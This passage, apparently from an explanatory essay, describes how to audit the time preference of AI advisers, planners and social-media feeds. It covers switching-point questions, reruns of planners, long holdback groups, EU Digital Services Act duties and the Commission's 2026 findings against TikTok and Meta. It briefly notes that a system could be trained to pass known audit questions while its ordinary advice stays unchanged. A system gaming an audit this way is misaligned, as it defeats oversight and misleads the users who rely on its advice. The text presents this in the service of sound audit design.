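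The code contains the discount factor (γ), the length of a step and the horizon, while the training signal determines which outcomes can earn any reward. Inspecting them can show that a claim is false. For example, anyone can see from X's published formula that it leaves out a reader's welfare next year. But inspection can rarely confirm a claim, because a designer can offset a low γ through the reward, and a program trained with a high γ may still favor immediate gains. A language model's code may not contain a discount rate at all.

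An auditor with full access could also examine a model's internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's time preference from that activity, and the best one, at layer 26, was 99.2% accurate. But changing the activity in that layer had only a weak effect on the model's choices, and the largest shifts came from changing activity in layers 19 to 22. An auditor who can read a preference inside a model may therefore not have found what controls its advice.

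An auditor can test a system's behaviour, which is what affects users, without seeing any of the operator's files. But the tests cover only the situations the auditor thought of, and they don't show why the system gave its answers.

### Finding the rate in the answers

The simplest behavioural audit looks for the amount at which the advice changes. The auditor asks an adviser to recommend either £100 now or a larger sum in twenty years, and raises the later sum until the adviser prefers it. If that happens at £180, the implied discount rate is

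(180/100)^(1/20) − 1 ≈ 3% a year

An adviser with a stated discount rate of 2% a year should switch from recommending £100 now to recommending a payment in twenty years when that payment reaches about £149. An auditor can find the actual switching point by starting with a range of £100 to £400, asking about the midpoint, and keeping the half that contains the switch. After seven questions, the remaining range is about £2 wide. Longer delays make it easier to distinguish between rates. Over twenty years, raising the rate from 2% to 3% moves the switching point from £149 to £181, but over one year it moves it only from £102 to £103.

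A switch at £180 doesn't prove that the adviser has broken its rule. If it applied a 2% rate and assumed a 1% chance each year that the later payment would fall through, it would switch at about £182. If it assumed 2% inflation, £180 would imply a rate of only about 1% after inflation. The questions should therefore state that both sums are certain and in today's prices. The auditor can then drop those assurances to see how much difference they make.

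Moving both payments further into the future tests whether the discount rate is constant. If the choice is between £100 in twenty years and a larger sum in forty, an adviser with a constant 3% rate still switches at about £180. An adviser with a hyperbolic discount curve that gave the same first answer switches at about £144. An adviser with a hidden fifty-year horizon will refuse any sum offered in year 60.

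The auditor should repeat the questions for health and for nature, where the stated rule may require different answers. Take an invented adviser whose specification sets pure time preference at zero, η at 1 and consumption growth at 2%. It also assumes that wetland services shrink by 1% a year and sets ξ, the scarcity parameter, at 1. The discount rates are then 2% for money, zero for healthy years of life, which count as welfare, and about −1% for wetland services. In each case the adviser can have 100 units now or some other amount in twenty years:

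| Benefit | Switch under the stated rule | Observed switch, later option listed first | Observed switch, later option listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pounds | 149 | 150 | 210 |
| Healthy years of life | 100 | 178 | 183 |
| Hectares of wetland in service for a year | 82 | none up to 10,000 | none up to 10,000 |

On money, the adviser's implied rate is 2% in one order and 3.8% in the other. The average switching point of 180 would suggest 3%, a rate the adviser uses in neither order. Its answers on health are stable, so an auditor who checked only for consistency would have passed them, but they are wrong because the adviser applied a rate of about 3% to welfare that the rule doesn't discount.

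The wetland answers could mean that the adviser gives later services no weight, or that it forbids any loss of existing wetland. The auditor can test which by shortening the delay to a month. An adviser that ignores distant benefits should then accept a large enough gain, while one that forbids any loss should still refuse. The auditor also has to start the later amount below 100 hectares, because under the rule 82 hectares in service in twenty years are worth as much as 100 today.

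Using different discount rates for different benefits is not in itself a fault, but it is a fault if the rate changes when only the wording does, for instance when a question gives a date instead of a number of years, or describes a benefit as a loss avoided. In that case no single rate describes the system, and the auditor should report the range. An operator couldn't honestly claim a rate of 2% just because 2% falls within that range. Published tests of language models found answers that changed when only the order of the options did.

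Models also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so the auditor should repeat each question and find the amount at which the model chooses the later option half the time. With three kinds of benefit, four delays, two orders, three wordings, seven amounts and ten repetitions, the audit takes 5,040 questions, which a program can ask cheaply.

An operator who knows the test questions can train the system to answer them correctly without changing its ordinary advice. An auditor should therefore keep some questions secret, put them inside ordinary requests about pensions or flood walls, and compare the answers with a sample of the advice that real users received.

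### Rerunning a planner

With a planner, an auditor can change the settings and watch what happens. In the basin, the floor on the river's flow would make the planner recommend Refill whatever the other settings, so the auditor has to switch it off first. The reruns below are in millions of pounds, at present value:

| Settings | Pump | Refill | Should recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| As specified: 2%, 50 years, aquifer worth 250 at the end | 224 | 250 | Refill |
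| Rate of 2.5%, with the end value recalculated | 209 | 200 | Pump |
| 2%, 50 years, no end value | 224 | 157 | Pump |
| 2%, 120 years, no end value | 224 | 227 | Refill |
| 2%, 50 years, aquifer worth 170 at the end | 224 | 220 | Pump |

The auditor can calculate the last column in a spreadsheet. If the planner's recommendation differs from that column in any row, the planner isn't applying its stated settings. The top row alone would prove little, since a planner that actually used 1%, or one programmed always to favour Refill, would give the same recommendation.

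The reruns also show that the decision depends on the value assigned to the aquifer at the end of the planning horizon. With a fifty-year horizon, Refill wins only if a full aquifer is worth more than about £180 million in year 50. If the planner ignores that end value, Refill wins only with a horizon of about 115 years or more. An official who wanted Pump could therefore leave the closely watched discount rate at 2% and lower the estimate of the aquifer's value instead.

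An auditor can also change the horizon to see which parts of a plan depend on it. If extending the 33-year fishing plan to 43 years moved its large final harvest to year 43, the harvest's timing would be an artefact of the horizon rather than a response to the state of the fish stock.

To change the discount rate of a program that has learned its policy, engineers usually have to retrain it, unless they designed it to take γ as an input. The auditor can instead infer a rate from what the policy does. In the costless fishery with a growth rate of 8% and room for 100,000 tonnes of fish, a planner that keeps 25,000 tonnes in the sea behaves as if its discount rate were 4%.

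But that inference is imprecise, because quite different stocks earn almost the same reward. A program trained imperfectly at a rate of 2% might keep 30 thousand tonnes, from which an auditor would infer a rate of 3.2%, or 45 thousand tonnes, from which the auditor would infer 0.8%. This evidence doesn't justify accusing the operator of using a hidden rate, but the operator should still explain why the stock differs from the one the rule implies.

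### Long-running comparison groups for feeds

A feed can't be asked to choose between £100 and £180, but a platform can measure its effects on users by keeping a long-running comparison group, which engineers often call a holdback. The platform picks perhaps 1% of users at random and leaves them on the old ranking for a year or more while everyone else gets the new versions. Because the groups were assigned at random, the platform can attribute a later difference in sleep, mood or regret to the ranking changes if the difference is too large to be due to chance.

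The lost revenue is usually small. If the new ranking earns 2% more per user, withholding it from 1% of users costs about 0.02% of revenue. Getting enough survey responses is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in a well-being score, a platform needs about 6,300 completed surveys in each group. For a difference of 0.02, which could still matter across hundreds of millions of users, it needs about 39,000. Only about 40% of the participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge answered its final survey. At that rate, the platform would have to recruit nearly 100,000 people for each group to detect the smaller difference.

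Drop-out can also bias the result. Suppose 100 users each rate their evenings at 6 out of 10. A new feed lowers the rating to 2 for 20 of them, and 15 of those 20 quit. The average for all 100 has fallen to 5.2, but a survey of the 85 who remain gives 5.8. The platform therefore has to survey the people who left and count them in the group it originally assigned them to.

The product keeps changing during a long experiment. After a year, most users may have received dozens of new versions, while the comparison group may still have an old ranking that no longer suits the app. The experiment then measures the combined effect of a year's changes and can't show which one was harmful. The groups also affect each other. If creators make videos to suit the new ranking, those videos appear in the comparison group's feed too, which can make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

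To learn how a company weighed a change's effects, an auditor needs the record of which changes it launched and which it rejected, because even a perfect experiment measures only the effects themselves. Suppose a change added 1% to viewing time and lowered satisfaction a month later by 1%. If the company launched it knowing both figures, it valued the added viewing time at least as much as the lost satisfaction. Many such decisions would let the auditor estimate the rate at which the company trades satisfaction for viewing time. That rate shows how the company weighs users' welfare only if the satisfaction measure is a valid proxy for welfare.

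### What European law makes platforms disclose

Outsiders can't form comparison groups inside a company or read its launch records without its cooperation. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), gives regulators and some researchers ways to obtain evidence. The final text from the Council of the EU contains these duties, most of which apply only to "very large" platforms and search engines:

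- Article 27: a platform must explain in its terms, in plain language, which criteria matter most in its recommender system and why they have the importance they do. Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.
- Article 34: at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact, the company must assess the systemic risks of its service. These include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and the company must consider how its recommender design affects them.
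- Article 35: it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which may include testing and adapting the recommender.
- Article 37: it must pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and no firm may do the job for more than ten years in a row. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or to justify not doing so.
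- Article 40: it must give regulators the data they need to check compliance and, on request, explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. It must also give data to approved researchers who study systemic risks, although it can ask to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

Together these duties cover the stated rule, the code and, through researchers, the system's behaviour. But they don't require a platform to state how much weight it gives a user's later welfare relative to a minute of viewing now. A platform could satisfy Article 27 by naming predicted viewing time as its main criterion and giving a reason. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, so a platform could receive a positive opinion even if nobody had measured its implied weighting. Under Article 42, the company must publish the risk assessment and the audit report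 within three months of receiving the audit report, but it may remove confidential parts.

Ecological effects are largely outside these duties. Article 34 lists illegal content, fundamental rights, civic debate and elections, public security, gender-based violence, public health, minors and personal well-being, but not the environment or future generations. The clause on fundamental rights names several of them "in particular", so other rights could also count. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an article on environmental protection, but it sets a principle for the Union's policies instead of giving individuals a right. A lawyer could try to argue that these provisions create a duty, but the argument would be weak.

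The law also does little for people who don't exist yet, since it doesn't require anybody to weigh their interests. It covers "foreseeable" effects without setting a time limit, which can include effects on a fourteen-year-old's health at thirty, and perhaps on public health further ahead. A planner that sets fishing quotas or manages an aquifer is neither a platform nor a search engine, so none of these articles applies to it. Any duty to audit the basin planner would have to come from other legislation.

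### The findings against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, announced three sets of preliminary findings about how feeds affect their users.

The earliest, on 6 February, concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and TikTok's personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls. It wanted TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. Computer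 Weekly reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

On 10 July, the European Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It found that Meta had also ignored information about minors' use at night, and had not considered how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. It asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Duffy's *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* reports Meta's reply that the findings overlooked its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit it to 15 minutes a day.

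The third set, on 6 November, concerned the content of TikTok's "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image are shown more and more of them. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its algorithm could lead people into them. It also found that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express wish to see less of something, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm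 in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok told Reuters the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that its users have direct control over what they see.

If TikTok stopped using viewing time to rank videos, it would no longer treat a user's inability to look away as approval. But it would also lose evidence about videos that people watch for good reasons, and a ranking based on likes would still depend on immediate reactions. Regular testing may help users more in the long run, provided that TikTok measures how users are doing weeks or months later and not just how varied their feeds are.

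None of the three cases has reached a final decision. By 24 November the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking the Act five times but had not fined it, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). TikTok could still reply in writing or offer changes to avoid a penalty. Around the start of December, Meta made commitments on the reporting of illegal content, but the case on addictive design continued, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. A separate inquiry into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still open in July. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6% of that company's yearly worldwide turnover.

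That could take a long time. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), by Julian Morgan, notes that the Commission's decision against X came about seventeen months after its preliminary findings. At the same pace, the cases would end in July 2027, December 2027 and April 2028, before any appeals. Morgan thinks the Commission might lose in court, because Articles 34 and 35 don't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll, and the Commission has not used its power to issue guidelines clarifying the duty. He accepts that the harm is real. His argument is weaker against the demand for testing, since Article 35 expressly lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the possible measures.

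Outsiders have had little chance to judge the evidence. As of March 2026, the Commission had not yet published the full February findings against TikTok (Verfassungsblog, 2026). In October 2025, it had preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to data (EUobserver, *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*).

In the TikTok case, an unnamed Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of users choose the feed without personalisation, Infobae reports. This might mean that nearly everybody prefers the personalised feed on reflection, but it could also mean that few people know about the alternative or that the alternative is dull. If a platform offers only a compulsive feed and a boring one, its users' choices don't show how they weigh present gains against long-term welfare.

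### When the outcomes arrive after the audit

An obvious objection to such testing is that the most important outcomes come too late to observe. An auditor who spends six months on the basin planner won't see whether the wells are still fresh in fifty years, and no survey today can show what a teenager will think of TikTok at forty.

An auditor can test a system's weighting as soon as it makes a recommendation, without waiting for the outcome. If the system recommends taking £100 now over £170 in twenty years, with both sums certain, its implied annual discount rate is above 2.7%. However, nobody can verify in advance the forecasts to which the system applies its weights.

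A system can pass an audit of its discount rate and still give bad advice if its forecasts are wrong, so the forecasts need separate tests. One way to test them is to give the system only the data available in 1990 and compare its forecasts for 2020 with what happened. This works poorly for a language model trained on text about 2020. It also can't cover events without precedent. For example, a fish stock near an unknown threshold may look healthy until it collapses.

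The operator can also commit to early predictions. Under Refill, the authority might predict that well levels will stay within half a metre of where they are now for five years, and promise a review if they don't. A correct prediction is weak evidence about year 50, but a wrong one is a good reason to stop trusting the model while the aquifer is still usable. Where waiting for evidence could mean a permanent loss, it is safer to set a minimum level that can be measured now than to rely on a forecast.

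Later auditors will also need the old forecasts, settings and software versions to tell whether a bad outcome came from the weighting or from chance. Article 34 requires platforms to keep the supporting documents for a risk assessment for at least three years. A company that kept them only that long could destroy the evidence about a fifteen-year-old's feed before that user turned nineteen.
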